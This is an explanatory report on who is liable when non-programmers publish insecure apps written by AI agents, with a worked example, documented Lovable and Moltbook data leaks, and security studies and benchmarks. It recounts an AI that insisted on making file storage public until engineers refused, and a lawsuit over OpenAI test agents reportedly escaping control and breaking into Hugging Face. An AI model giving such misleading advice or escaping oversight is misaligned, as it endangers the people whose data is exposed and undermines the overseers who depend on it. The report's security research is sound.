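# Liability for insecure software built by non-programmers with AI agents

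## Who is involved when a non-programmer publishes an app built by AI?

Since about 2025, people who never learned to program have been able to make working software by describing it on a website. An AI agent (a language model with tools for writing and running code) produces the app. The user then clicks a button to publish it on the internet, and customers or patients begin to enter their details. If the app leaks or loses those details, someone may be liable, which means legally obliged to pay for the harm. With conventional software, the first candidate is usually the firm whose programmers wrote the code. There are more candidates when an agent wrote the code for someone who cannot read it.

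The common name for the practice is vibe coding. Andrej Karpathy, a computer scientist and co-founder of OpenAI, coined the term in a February 2025 post. He described accepting every change the AI proposed, pasting error messages back in until they went away, and trying to "forget that the code even exists". He thought this suited throwaway weekend projects. People now use the term for almost any programming with AI, but in the stricter sense it means making software by describing it to an AI and accepting the code without reading it. *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (Deng, Fan and Meng, 2026) distinguishes it from AI-assisted programming, where developers still design the software and review the code. In vibe coding, the agent also decides how the app is structured and whom it trusts, often with no human check.

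Karpathy could have read his code but chose not to, whereas many people who now vibe code cannot read theirs. *The VibeSec Reckoning* (Koul, Moss and colleagues, 2026) reserves the term "vibe coding" for what these people do and calls them "citizen builders". At Thoughtworks, the software consultancy where Koul, Moss and colleagues work, engineers took over a video tool that a marketing colleague had vibe coded. The AI recommended making the tool's file storage public, and when the engineers objected, it replied that every company does this. It produced a secure alternative only after they firmly refused. The engineers knew enough to refuse, but an untrained person would have had no grounds for doubting the AI's confident answer. From here on, "builder" means an untrained person who directs an AI agent to make an app and publishes it.

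The companies' own figures put the scale in the tens of millions, though some count projects and others count users. Lovable, a Swedish company that launched its app-building service in November 2024, reported in August 2026 that people had created more than 60 million projects with it. Apps made there drew over 900 million visits a month. People were starting about a million new projects each week in June, according to The Next Web, and the total had passed 70 million by September, according to the investor-research site Sacra. Lovable's American rival Replit had 50 million users in March 2026, including engineers as well as beginners, according to *Replit Secures $400M Series D Round at $9B Valuation* (Bowden, 2026). Base44, which belongs to the website company Wix, had 2 million users in November 2025, according to CTech's *Base44 becomes Wix's surprise growth engine with 2 million users,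 $50M ARR*.

A project may never become an app with users. Deng and colleagues found a live public version for 984 of the 8,695 web apps they collected, or about 11%. Their collection leaves out very small and undocumented projects, so the share of all projects started on these services may well differ. Even if only 1% of Lovable's projects were live, that would be more than half a million apps.

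Lovable's *A first look at the build economy* (2026) reports that 80% of its builders describe their roles as non-technical. Healthcare is among the industries they come from, and eight in ten people intend to make money from what they build. Someone in a non-technical role may still be able to read code, but Anthropic, whose Claude models Lovable uses, acknowledges in its customer story *Lovable helps anyone create software 20x faster with Claude* that Lovable's users often cannot, and so have to trust that the output works.

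### From a prompt to a public address

Suppose a physiotherapist who runs a small practice on her own wants patients to book appointments online and keep a diary of their exercises and pain between visits. She can't program, so she opens an account with a platform, a company such as Lovable, Replit or Base44 that sells an app-building agent and often hosts the finished app. She describes the app she wants in a paragraph.

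Her description first passes through the platform's agent harness, the software that gives a language model tools, instructions and checks. According to Anthropic, Lovable's main agent plans the work and assigns parts of it to subagents, with a model chosen to suit each part. One app can therefore contain code from several models, and it may be hard to tell afterwards which one wrote a faulty line. Each model also has a model developer, the company that trained it. Lovable is both the platform and, to some extent, a model developer, because it does further training on open-source models.

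The agent now writes code that displays the calendar and diary page in the patient's browser, and code that sets up a login and a database for the entries. A backend provider supplies the database and login, and sometimes the hosting. The best-known provider is Supabase, which the majority of AI app builders use, according to *Supabase Raises $500 Million at $10.5 Billion Valuation* (2026), a notice from Orrick, a law firm that advised the company.

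The platform determines whether the physiotherapist deals with a backend provider herself. Replit generates the code and also supplies the cloud infrastructure that runs it, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported. Lovable has offered a built-in backend since September 2025, Sacra notes, but a builder can connect Supabase instead. If the platform supplies the backend, she has a single supplier, but if she connects Supabase, she may also hold an account with a company whose product she does not understand.

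When she presses "publish", the app gets a public web address, which she sends to her patients, and they start writing. They are now among the affected people, meaning those whose data or interests the app can harm. So is the husband whom a patient mentions in a diary note, although he has never opened the app. If an intruder takes the diaries, the intruder is responsible too, but victims can seldom find intruders, let alone collect money from them, so the argument over liability is about everyone else in the chain.

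### What keeps a stranger out of the diaries

Here are three rows from the physiotherapist's diary table.

| Row | Patient | Date | Pain (0–10) | Note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Anna | 3 November | 7 | Woke twice, took codeine |
| 2 | Anna | 4 November | 5 | Did all the exercises |
| 3 | Ben | 4 November | 8 | Back at work, boss doesn't know about the injury |

In an older style of web app, a server between the browser and the database checks each request. Apps on Supabase often have no such server, and the code in the browser sends requests directly to the database. Supabase's *Securing your data* treats this as the usual choice for apps of this kind. When Anna opens her diary, her browser requests the rows that belong to her, and the database returns rows 1 and 2.

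Every such request carries a key, which is public because it sits in the code that each visitor's browser downloads. The key identifies the app, not the person using it. Supabase's documentation page *API keys* compares it to a key that is taped to a building's front door and opens only the lobby. The app's code requested only Anna's rows, but a stranger can copy the key from the page and send his own request for every row in the diary table.

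Row-level security should stop the stranger. It is a set of database rules that control who may read or change each record. A rule for the diary might allow a signed-in user to read a row only if the patient number on the row matches the user's own. Supabase's *Row Level Security* explains that the database in effect adds that condition to every query, whoever wrote it. Anna's browser sends proof of her login along with the key, so she still gets rows 1 and 2, while the stranger, who has no login, gets no rows.

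Without the rules, he gets all three rows and every other row in the table. He learns what Anna takes for the pain and what Ben is keeping from his employer. If the tables for bookings and contact details also lack rules, he gets names, phone numbers and the hours when people are away from home. Security specialists call this broken access control, meaning that the app fails to check whether a user is allowed to see or do something. eSecurity Planet's *OWASP Top 10 2025 Released*, an overview of a standard list of web-app risks, lists it first. It is one kind of vulnerability, a flaw that an attacker can use to read, change or block data or systems.

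A rule can also exist but be wrong. The physiotherapist has to read everyone's diary, so the agent must write a rule that identifies her. If the rule checks for the word "therapist" in a part of the profile that users can edit, any patient can add that word to their own profile and read every diary. Supabase warns against relying on that kind of field.

A builder who tests the app by clicking through it probably won't notice any of this. If the agent turns on row-level security but writes no rules, the diary page comes up empty and she complains, although this mistake is harmless. The dangerous mistake is never turning on row-level security, and her testing doesn't catch it because everything works.

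Supabase has been changing its default security settings. Tables that a person creates in its dashboard now have row-level security from the start, as Supabase noted in a review of its security work in 2025, but an agent can create tables by command without using the dashboard. Under the old defaults, outside requests could also reach every new table immediately, with permission to read, add, change and delete data. In April, Supabase (2026) explained that it was dropping this default because agents now create tables, often without human review. When the company started, a human reviewed each change to the database and turned on the security rules in the process.

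On 30 May 2026 the company began moving new projects to a default that blocks outside requests to a new table until someone grants access. It scheduled the same change for existing projects for 30 October, but tables made before the switch keep their old permissions. When an app runs into a closed table, the error message includes the command that would open it, so that an agent can correct the error. An agent that runs the command without adding row rules exposes the diaries again.

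The physiotherapist's app can go wrong in two ways that the law may treat differently. In the first, strangers copy the diaries. The entries stay in place, so she may not find out for months. Her patients lose their privacy, and Ben may lose his job. In the second, someone exploits the same missing rules to delete the table. This exposes no one's secrets, but it destroys the treatment history, and if she has no backup she may set exercises too heavy for an injury she can no longer look up. The first resembles a case that Deng and colleagues found, in which a live vibe-coded platform for a healthcare provider exposed a large volume of customer information through broken access control.

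### Four legal routes

An injured patient has four ways to look for a responsible party, and may be able to use more than one at once. A patient who wins may still be unable to collect if the defendant has too little money or insurance to pay. Lawyers call such a defendant judgment-proof, and a sole practitioner with an uninsured app could easily be one.

Anna can normally bring a contract claim only against the physiotherapist, because a contract binds the people who made it. The physiotherapist promised her treatment and perhaps, in the app's terms, confidentiality. Anna normally has no contract with the platform, and is even less likely to have one with the model developer. The physiotherapist can then bring her own claim against the platform, whose terms she accepted when she signed up. But the platform wrote those terms, and software companies commonly use such terms to cap their liability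 or make the customer responsible for checking the output.

Negligence is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care, and it does not require an agreement between the parties. The patient must show that the defendant owed her a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused a kind of harm the law compensates. It is unclear what care the law expects from a non-programmer who cannot read her own app's code, though she could have paid for a security check or kept health notes out of the app. It is also unclear whether a platform owes a duty to patients it has never dealt with. In the United States, the economic loss rule generally bars negligence claims for purely financial harm, which makes it harder for a patient who lost only money to recover.

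Under strict product liability, if the patient shows that a product was defective and that the defect harmed her, the maker must pay even if it did everything a careful maker would do. Courts and legislatures developed the doctrine for physical goods such as cars and bottled drinks, and whether it applies to software has long been disputed. The European Union settled part of that dispute by extending strict product liability to software in its Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853. The remaining question is whether the maker of the diary app is the physiotherapist who ordered and published it or the platform whose agent wrote it.

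Under regulation, a legislature sets duties in advance, and an authority can enforce them with orders and fines, in some cases before anyone has been harmed. Under EU and UK data protection law, the main duties fall on the controller, whoever decides why and how personal data are used. A physiotherapist who decides to collect pain diaries fits that description even if she cannot read code. The Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/2847, sets security duties for makers of digital products. A fine does not compensate Anna, but she can also claim under EU and UK data protection law for damage that a breach of its rules has caused her.

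## What has happened when such apps exposed people's data?

The physiotherapist example is hypothetical, but similar leaks have happened. Security researchers brought most of the well-documented ones to light by showing that strangers could take people's data. They seldom showed that a criminal had taken it, which matters because a person suing for negligence has to prove harm. The published accounts describe who blamed whom and who fixed the fault, but mention no payment to anyone whose data leaked.

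### 170 apps and one disputed flaw

On 20 March 2025 Matt Palmer, who worked in developer relations at Lovable's rival Replit, altered a request from Linkable, a site made with Lovable that turned LinkedIn profiles into web pages, to its database. He got back the whole table of users, including about 500 email addresses. The table had no working row-level security, Palmer explained in *Statement on CVE-2025-48757* (2025), the same gap that would expose the physiotherapist's diaries. According to Palmer, Lovable denied on Twitter that anything was wrong, then deleted its posts and took down the site, which later came back with a $2 fee.

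To find out whether Linkable was an exception, Palmer and a colleague, Kody Low, wrote a script that opened the home page of each app in Lovable's showcase, recorded its database requests, and repeated each one asking for every row. By 21 March the script had found 303 unprotected addresses in 170 of the 1,645 projects, about 10%. The exposed data included names, phone numbers, payment details and private keys for services such as Google Maps. The script never logged in or went beyond the home page, so it could have missed leaks elsewhere in the same apps. The list of projects also came from a leak, because the showcase site's own database lacked access rules.

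Lovable acknowledged Palmer's email on 24 March but, by his account, never answered it. On 14 April an engineer at the data-analysis company Palantir independently found the flaw and posted about extracting people's debts and home addresses. Palmer and Low then sent a formal notice to Lovable and Supabase, giving them 45 days before publication. Ten days later Lovable released a security scan. Palmer objected that the scan checked only whether a table had an access rule, not whether the rule was correct.

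Palmer returned to Linkable, which a Lovable employee maintained, on 24 May. The site now had rules that appeared to work for signed-in visitors. But when Palmer removed the proof of login from his request, the database let him read the records and add one that listed him as having paid the $2. If a Lovable employee could leave that hole after a warning, a builder with no training had little chance of noticing it.

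On 29 May the finders published the flaw as CVE-2025-48757, an entry in a public catalogue of software flaws. Each entry names an affected product, so this one treated the missing rules in many separate apps as a single defect in Lovable. Lovable disagreed, and the copy of the entry kept by the US standards agency NIST, *CVE-2025-48757 Detail* (2025), is labelled "disputed". The stated reason is that each Lovable customer "accepts a responsibility over protecting the data of their application". The copy kept by Spain's cybersecurity institute, INCIBE's *CVE-2025-48757* (2025), still included the objection when it was last changed in April 2026. It lists a severity score of 9.3 out of 10, which counts as critical.

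Lovable had a point, because its customers chose what data to collect and often held the database account themselves. Palmer had guessed in his first email that many users did not understand the security settings. But a customer's acceptance of responsibility applies only between that customer and Lovable. It may defeat the customer's own claim against Lovable, but the people whose data leaked never agreed to it.

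The objection also assumes that customers could do what they had agreed to do. Palmer's technical notice, *CVE-2025-48757* (2025), listed no corrected version of Lovable, so each owner had to fix their own app. It advised owners to turn on row-level security, write a rule for each table in the database's command language, and then test the app by trying to break into it. This advice is reasonable for a programmer, but a builder would in effect have to hire one to follow it. Palmer also complained that Lovable had not even notified the owners.

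Palmer's employer competes with Lovable, so his account of the company's behaviour warrants some caution. But the Palantir engineer also found the flaw, so the evidence for it does not depend on Palmer alone.

### Moltbook

Moltbook, a social network on which AI agents post and comment, became famous within days of its launch in January 2026. Its founder said on X that he "didn't write a single line of code" and had supplied only a vision for the technical architecture. The site was therefore vibe-coded, although someone who can envision a technical architecture may know more about software than the non-programmers this report is mainly about.

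Researchers at Wiz, a cloud-security company, browsed Moltbook as ordinary visitors and within minutes found its public Supabase key in the site's code. It is normal for this key to be visible, but the database had no row-level security, so anyone with the key could read and change all of it, according to Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook*. Fortune (2026) reported that visitors didn't need an account to do this. Another researcher, Jameson O'Reilly, independently found the same flaw.

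About 4.75 million records were exposed, including 35,000 email addresses and 1.5 million access tokens. Each token would have let a stranger take over an agent's account. The database also held 4,060 private conversations between agents, some of which contained keys to the agents' owners' OpenAI accounts. A thief could have used such a key at the owner's expense. In the United States, the economic loss rule might then have blocked the owner's negligence claim.

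Wiz contacted Moltbook's maintainer at 21:48 UTC on 31 January, and the site was secure by 01:00 the next day, after four rounds of fixes. The first two stopped outsiders from reading the most sensitive tables, but Wiz found that it could still rewrite any post on the site. After a third fix prevented that, Wiz found more open tables, including one with the email addresses of 29,631 people who had signed up for a future product. Moltbook's team made the changes, but specialists checked each one without charge, and a founder working alone could easily have stopped after the first fix.

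Moltbook's team thanked Wiz for its report, and Wiz was gentle with the team. It traced the leak to a single database setting and proposed that AI assistants turn on row-level security by default, a fix that the tools' makers would have to implement. Wiz sells security products, so it benefits from attention to such flaws, but it published enough technical detail for others to judge the finding. It did not name the AI tool that wrote Moltbook, so a user who wanted to sue the tool's maker would first have to identify it.

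### The exam app

In February 2026 Taimur Khan, a technology entrepreneur, found 16 vulnerabilities, six of them critical, in an app for writing exam questions and managing grades. Lovable hosted the app and featured it on its Discover page, where it had more than 100,000 views. The app exposed 18,697 user records, including 4,538 student accounts, according to The Next Web's *Lovable left thousands of projects exposed for 48 days*. Some users were from the University of California's Berkeley and Davis campuses, and others were probably schoolchildren.

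The most serious flaw was a backwards login check, which blocked people who had signed in and gave full access to people who had not. TechRadar's *Vibe coding service Lovable accused of hosting malware-ridden apps* reported that a stranger could look up every user, read grade submissions, change credit balances, send bulk email and delete accounts. The flaw could thus have caused both harms in the physiotherapist's example, stolen secrets and destroyed records. Khan suggested that the error went unnoticed because nobody properly reviewed what the AI generated.

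Khan reported the flaws to Lovable's support desk, which closed his ticket without a reply, according to The Next Web. A Lovable spokesperson told journalists that every project gets a free security scan before publication and that acting on the results is up to the developer. Lovable also said that it did not host the app's database and that the app's creator was fixing the flaws, according to Rankiteo's *Supabase and Lovable*. SC Media's *Lovable platform faces scrutiny over app vulnerabilities and data leak* noted that the company's position drew criticism.

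The scan's value as a defence depends on what it found in this app. If it flagged the backwards check, the creator published despite a warning, but if it missed the check, the creator had a reassuring result from the company whose agent wrote the mistake. The location of the database matters less, because the faulty check was in the app's own code. Lovable also recommended the app to visitors while the app was leaking data, so it did more than supply a tool.

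### Lovable's own leak

The faults in these three cases were in apps that customers had published, but in April 2026 there was a fault in Lovable's own system, and its first victims were Lovable's customers. A researcher who posts as weezerOSINT showed that anyone with a free account could open other people's projects and read their source code and their conversations with the AI. In a post quoted by The Stack, a technology news site, the researcher said that customers describe their business in these conversations, paste in error logs and sometimes share passwords. *Lovable denies mass data breach* (Dharampal-Hornby, 2026) reported the researcher's claim to have read a chat containing names, email addresses and dates of birth, which screenshots appeared to confirm.

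The damage could also reach a customer's own users. One project belonged to Connected Women in AI, a Danish nonprofit. Its source code contained credentials for its Supabase database, and the exposed data included people's names, job titles and customer numbers from the payment company Stripe, The Next Web reported. If the credentials were only the public key, the nonprofit's tables must also have lacked proper access rules. In that case, faults in Lovable's system and in the app would together have exposed these people, and a court would have to divide the blame.

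Researchers had tried to warn Lovable through HackerOne, a company that receives and sorts vulnerability reports for its clients, but HackerOne's staff closed the reports without passing them on. Lovable changed its explanation of the incident twice in three days. CommunityOne's *Lovable Clarifies Public Project Chat Visibility* reproduces the first two explanations, both from 20 April, and Lovable gave the third in *Our response to the April 2026 incident* (2026).

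| Statement | Access to chats | Access to source code | Why the warnings failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 April, first | Possible in the past, now closed; "We did not suffer a data breach" | Intentional for public projects | No explanation |
| 20 April, second | Reopened by accident in February | Part of what "public" had always meant | HackerOne's staff thought open chats were intended |
| 22 April | Reopened by accident in February | Also reopened by accident in February | Lovable had given HackerOne outdated documentation |

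With each change, Lovable accepted more responsibility. On 20 April the company described open source code as a design choice, but two days later it listed that among its mistakes. It also stopped attributing the failed warnings to a misunderstanding by HackerOne and accepted responsibility for what HackerOne's staff knew.

In its final account, Lovable also reported a longer delay than the researcher had alleged. The researcher dated the first report to 3 March, 48 days before the leak became public. Lovable dated it to 22 February, 57 days before, and acknowledged that the projects had been open since 3 February.

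The researcher's and Lovable's accounts still differ on whether Lovable quietly fixed the flaw for new projects only. The researcher concluded that it had, after finding that outsiders could access an older project but not one created in April 2026. Lovable's account includes no such fix. New projects had been private by default since November 2025, which may be the only reason outsiders could not access the April project.

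Lovable shut off access within two hours of the public post. It then began making almost all public projects private and promised to contact owners whose projects other users might have viewed. The account contains no offer of compensation.

Lovable blamed its customers in 2025, but that would be hard to do here. Their only part in this leak was having a project marked "public", which was the only option on the free plan in the early days. Lovable concedes that many users, especially non-technical ones, thought "public" meant that people could visit the finished app. Still, the people in the nonprofit's records had dealt with the nonprofit and may never have heard of Lovable, so they would probably complain to the nonprofit first, even though the leak began at the platform.

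### Larger discoveries in late 2026

A much larger set of exposed Lovable apps came to light in November 2026. MovilZona's *Grave problema de seguridad* (2026) reports that an investigation by Crissy Field covered 159,041 Lovable apps and found 24,664 with open databases. Anyone could access passports, contracts and more than 200,000 messages without a password. *Lovable AI Data Leak* (Ganglani, 2026) puts the number of apps leaking private data at about 4,000. Both figures can be right, because an open database may contain only data that isn't private, such as a price list. The smaller figure is a better estimate of how many apps put people at risk.

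Palmer had warned Lovable 20 months earlier. Some of the open apps may be old ones that nobody has touched since. If so, they show the problem with relying on each owner to make repairs. Someone who built an app in a weekend and then lost interest is unlikely to come back to correct its database rules, but the data stay online.

Other apps leaked data because anyone could open them, not because of a fault in their database rules. On 10 November the security firm Claroc reported that 35,578 live apps made with the Build mode of the chatbot Grok opened without a sign-in. Many were harmless. Others contained a hospital's staff roster and a clinical briefing on an intensive-care patient, according to Popular AI's *Researchers found 35,578 Grok-built apps open to strangers* (2026). The patient presumably never used the app and had no say in what went into it.

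Grok's Build mode generates an app and publishes it from the same chat, and the app's maker chooses how to share it. Responsibility may therefore depend on how clearly the product explained that choice. The security firm Red Access had raised a similar concern in May, when it told Axios, for *AI vibe-coding apps leak sensitive data* (2026), that some tools made apps public unless users changed a setting. Grok's platform and model also come from the same company, so a claimant doesn't have to work out whether the platform or the model developer made the mistake.

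### Whom the injured have sued

Tea, a dating-safety app for women, exposed selfies, photographs of identity documents and more than a million direct messages in two breaches in 2025. It is not established that AI wrote any of Tea's code, so the case is only a comparison. 404 Media, which first revealed both breaches, reported that Griselda Reyes, a Californian user, had filed a class action on behalf of affected users. In her complaint, she called the attack "massive and preventable" and sought to hold the app's operator responsible.

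Users whose data is exposed will naturally sue the operator, because they know its name, gave it their data, and don't need to find out who wrote the code. If an AI agent had written all of Tea, Reyes could have made much the same complaint, because handling identity documents carelessly is wrong no matter who or what produced the software. An operator that loses such a case can try to recover the money from its suppliers.

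That approach works less well when the builder cannot pay a judgment, as may be true of the physiotherapist. Her patients would then have a reason to pursue the platform from the start.

In November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the model developer OpenAI over allegedly unsafe testing. The company's agents reportedly escaped control more than 80 times and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The suit concerns what agents did while OpenAI was testing them, not the safety of an app that an agent wrote for a customer, so it is unlikely to settle whether Anna could sue the maker of the tool behind her diary.

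The published accounts of the Lovable scan, Moltbook, the exam app and Lovable's own leak describe no lawsuit, fine or settlement. This is weak evidence that there were none, because regulators can investigate for a long time before announcing anything, and small claims against small businesses rarely make the news. Many of the people affected may also not know that they could claim. The researchers wrote to the platforms and the app owners, so unless an owner passed the warning on, the people in the database would have had to read about the leak in the press and recognise the app.

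## How often are AI-built apps insecure?

To estimate how common insecure apps are, researchers have to pick apps without knowing what is wrong with them, then count how many have problems. A list of leaks from the news can't show this, because it includes only cases where somebody looked for a problem and found one. Several groups have done such counts, and their results range from about 0.5% to 91%, mostly because they counted different things.

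### An audit of 200 live apps

The most careful count is by Deng and colleagues, who released their study in June 2026 and later revised it. Apps carry no label saying that an AI wrote them, so the team searched GitHub, a site where people share code, for traces left by AI tools. For example, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, leaves a settings folder in a project's files, and Lovable writes its name into the web page's author field. The team found 74,800 projects with such traces, then removed tutorials, projects with almost no documentation, and very small or very large ones, which left 38,078.

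Because a trace proves only that an AI touched the project, the team went through each project's history of saved changes, which coding agents usually sign. The team counted a project as vibe-coded only if an AI had made the first change and AI signatures covered at least 90% of the changes and 90% of the lines of code. That left 9,041 projects, nearly all web apps. The team then randomly selected 200 of the 984 web apps that had a live public version.

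Two AI agents, Claude Code and GitHub Copilot, then audited the code of every app, each using two different sets of security instructions. They filed 11,150 reports. Merging duplicates and removing flaws that a person had introduced left 2,125 flaws. Another agent tried to exploit each one on the live site without doing harm, and discarded those that clearly could not be exploited. Two of the researchers separately examined the remaining 1,287 and kept the 1,186 that both judged exploitable.

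The process could also have missed flaws, so two outside security researchers audited 20 of the apps without seeing its results. They found nothing new. On Juice Shop, a deliberately insecure practice app, the process caught 95.7% of the known flaws. The count for these 200 apps is therefore probably close to right.

Of the 200 apps, 182 (91%) had at least one vulnerability. Allowing for sampling error, the share among all 984 live apps is probably between about 86% and 94%. Half of the vulnerable apps had six or more flaws. The researchers rated 18% of the flaws critical and 47% high, about 66% together, and 9% low. The 66% is the share of flaws that were serious, not the share of apps with a serious flaw.

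Broken access control was the most common kind of flaw, affecting 64% of the apps. Nearly four in five of these cases were critical or high in severity. Injection, where an app treats what a visitor types as a command, affected 54%. Failures in checking who is logged in affected 51.5%.

The physiotherapist's app would be small, and small apps had fewer flaws, but a single flaw could be enough to expose the diary table. The 15 apps with no more than 5,000 lines of code averaged about two flaws each, compared with twelve in the 24 largest. The small apps had more flaws for their size, at 0.85 per thousand lines compared with 0.22.

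The bigger doubt is whether these 200 apps resemble hers. Deng and colleagues didn't establish whether the people behind the apps could program. Claude Code works from a command line, which programmers are used to, and a programmer who lets an agent do 90% of the work may still steer it away from mistakes. Untrained builders could therefore do worse than 91%, though that figure is already close to the maximum. On the other hand, public code on GitHub may include a good deal of coursework and demonstration projects that nobody felt a need to protect. An app counted as live if its link worked, whether or not it had any users or held any personal data, so some of the flaws, though real, may endanger nobody.

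Two checks support this result. The researchers analysed the Claude Code and Lovable projects separately and found similarly high rates in both groups. When they gave some of the original tasks to a newer model, GPT-5.6, it recreated the flaw in about a quarter of the runs, so the problem isn't confined to apps written by outdated models.

### Scans from outside

Deng and colleagues could read the code because its owners had published it. Most app owners keep at least part of their code private, so anyone studying those apps can examine only what visitors can see.

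Escape, a company that sells security scanners, scanned about 5,600 apps in 2025. About 4,000 came from Lovable's public launch directory, and the rest from other platforms, Reddit posts and a search engine for internet-connected machines. According to Escape's *Methodology*, the scanner read the code that each page sends to the browser, extracted any keys and database addresses, and tried requests without the usual proof of login. The company reported more than 2,000 vulnerabilities and over 400 exposed secrets, such as access keys. It also reported 175 exposures of personal data, including medical records and bank account numbers, even though it had skipped sites that were recognisably about health or education.

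That comes to about 0.36 flaws per app, whereas Deng and colleagues found 5.9. The apps themselves probably didn't differ sixteenfold. It is more likely that Escape's scanner found fewer flaws because it examined only the surface of each app and the company had set it to avoid any attack that might disrupt a site. Escape calls its totals a lower bound, which is fair, although a company that sells scanners has no reason to play the problem down. The 0.36 average doesn't show what share of apps had flaws, because a single app may account for ten of them.

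A larger scan by Red Access, an Israeli security firm, is much harder to interpret. In an article it contributed to The Hacker News (2026), the firm reported more than 380,000 publicly accessible "web assets" on the main vibe-coding platforms. About 5,000 of them looked corporate, and more than 2,000 of those held sensitive data without basic access controls. The article also advertises the firm's product, which monitors employees' browser sessions for this kind of activity.

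Axios reported that all 5,000 contained sensitive corporate data, which would be 1.3% of the 380,000. The firm's own account supports only about 0.5%, which is the better figure. TechTarget's *Research shows the vibe coding security crisis CIOs can't ignore* agrees with the firm, putting the share of the 5,000 with sensitive data at 40%.

Even the 0.5% is a poor measure of how often apps leak. The firm's team found apps by searching Google and Bing for the platforms' web domains along with other terms, according to a WIRED report quoted in Slashdot's *Thousands of Vibe-Coded Apps Expose Corporate and Personal Data*. The 380,000 therefore include many assets that the firm did not count as corporate, and some of those may leak too. One non-corporate exposure it showed to Axios was a couple's holiday plan for Belgium, including hotel and dinner reservations.

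The accounts also disagree about what the 5,000 were. Red Access described them as the assets that looked corporate, while WIRED described them as apps with virtually no security. If WIRED is right, 40% is the share of apps Red Access had already found open that held private data, and it does not measure how common the problem is among apps in general.

The platforms Lovable and Base44 told Axios that Red Access had withheld the addresses they needed to investigate, and Base44 added that the owners of two of its apps had made them public on purpose. An app without a login, such as a restaurant's menu page, may be working as its owner intended. But Axios checked several of the apps itself, and a health company probably did not intend to make its internal list of clinical trials public.

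Crissy Field's investigation of November 2026 gives a better denominator because it covered a large set of apps from one platform, Lovable. It found open databases in 15.5% of them. If the roughly 4,000 apps reported to be leaking private data come from the same set, they make up 2.5% of it.

### Tests of the models

Unlike scans and audits, which depend on what people happened to build, a controlled test gives every model the same task. An early test, from 2021, examined GitHub Copilot when it was a tool for completing lines of code. Deng and colleagues recount that about 40% of its completions contained a vulnerability when the prompts were chosen to make one likely. That result is out of date because the tool had little in common with an agent that builds a whole app.

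The most quoted number today comes from Veracode, another company that sells code scanners. Veracode's *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (2026) describes its test, which has 80 tasks. In each task, the model gets unfinished code with a comment describing what the code should do. The code can be finished in a safe or an unsafe way, and the comment doesn't mention security. Veracode's own scanner then checks the result for one of four flaws.

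In July 2025, Veracode's *AI-Generated Code Poses Major Security Risks* (2025) reported that models had introduced a vulnerability in 45% of cases. A year later the figure was 44%, according to Veracode's *LLMs Are Getting Smarter, But Not Safer* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did best in the 2026 tests, passing 68% of tasks, but this was below the 72% that Veracode (2025) had recorded for the smaller GPT-5 Mini in October 2025. By 2026 almost all the code that models wrote was free of syntax errors, but its security had barely improved.

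The average conceals a strange pattern, which appears in Veracode's *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026).

| Flaw | What an attacker can do with it | Tasks that models completed safely |
|---|---|---|
| Weak cryptography | Unscramble protected data | 87% |
| SQL injection | Slip commands to the database through a form | 83% |
| Cross-site scripting | Plant a script that runs in other visitors' browsers | 15% |
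| Log injection | Forge entries in the app's activity records | 12% |

Models usually avoid the first two flaws and nearly always introduce the last two, so the overall failure rate depends largely on which flaws were tested. Replacing log injection with another flaw that models handle well would lower the rate by almost 20 points. Each flaw has the same number of tasks, so the four pass rates should average 56%, the overall pass rate Veracode reports. They average 49%, and the company doesn't explain the difference in its post.

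More important here, the four flaws don't include broken access control, which is the most common flaw in AI-built apps. The best-known statistic about insecure AI code therefore gives almost no information about that flaw, or about whether a stranger could read Anna's diary.

Veracode also tests models on their own, while a builder uses an agent that can run its code and revise it. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on 186 features from open-source projects. A human programmer had originally written each feature with a vulnerability that someone later fixed. The researchers deleted the feature and asked an agent to write it again from a description that didn't mention security. One set of tests checked whether the new version worked, and another checked whether it had the original vulnerability. With the best agent, running Claude 4 Sonnet, 57% of the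 solutions worked, but only 11.8% of all solutions both worked and passed the security tests.

Newer agents do much better on this benchmark, called SusVibes. Endor Labs, which sells security tools for coding agents, maintains its own version, the *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark*. The best secure score on that version was 24% in the spring of 2026. *Better models are making agent patch review more expensive, not less* (Haynes, 2026) reports that it had risen to 37.4% by September. Claude Fable 5.1 achieved that score, and 87.2% of its solutions worked. GPT-6 Astra had a secure score of 34.1%, and 82.1% of its solutions worked.

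These scores are not strictly comparable with the original 11.8%, because Endor Labs tells its agents to follow good security practice and excludes some tasks where a model may remember the published fix. But the rise between spring and September happened within one version of the test, so Veracode's conclusion that security has stalled looks too pessimistic. Its July ranking also came out before Endor Labs had tested either of the two new models.

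Even with this improvement, 89 of the 156 Fable 5.1 solutions that worked were insecure. Haynes gives an example of why nobody would notice. In one task, the safe code copies some data and then records its length. If those two lines are swapped, the program still passes every ordinary test, but an attacker can get past a safety check.

SusVibes is deliberately hard. Every task comes from a place where a programmer once introduced a vulnerability, in projects that average 236,000 lines of code. Deng and colleagues object that SusVibes, like the similar benchmark SecureVibeBench, has agents extend software that people designed, whereas a vibe coder asks an agent to build the whole app.

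A small experiment by Ong and Vikati (2026) is closer to that situation. They asked Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex to build the same web app, with logins, file uploads and an administrator's page, without mentioning security defaults. Then they ran 33 attacks on the apps. Both agents scored 92–96% when the app used FastAPI, a ready-made foundation for web software, and 73–75% when it used Next.js, another foundation. About half of the gap came from protections that FastAPI supplies automatically. Two agents and two foundations are too few to settle much, but the foundation affected the scores far more than the agent did, and a builder may not know that there are different foundations to choose from.

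### How 91%, 45%, 10% and 1.3% can all be true

| Figure | What it counts | Out of | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 91% | Apps with at least one flaw of any kind | 200 live open-source apps | Reading the code, then trying the flaw on the live site |
| 45% | Tasks that models completed unsafely | 80 short coding tasks per model | An automatic scanner |
| 10% | Apps with database tables open to anyone | 1,645 apps in Lovable's showcase | A script that opened only the home page |
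| 1.3% (better: 0.5%) | Assets said to hold sensitive corporate data | About 380,000 public assets | Search engines, then a closer look |

The 45% is a rate per task and the 91% is a rate per app. An app needs many pieces of code to be safe, and one mistake is enough to put it among the 91%. Suppose an app has *n* places where the agent could make a security mistake, and the agent gets each one wrong with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance that the app has at least one flaw is then

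1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

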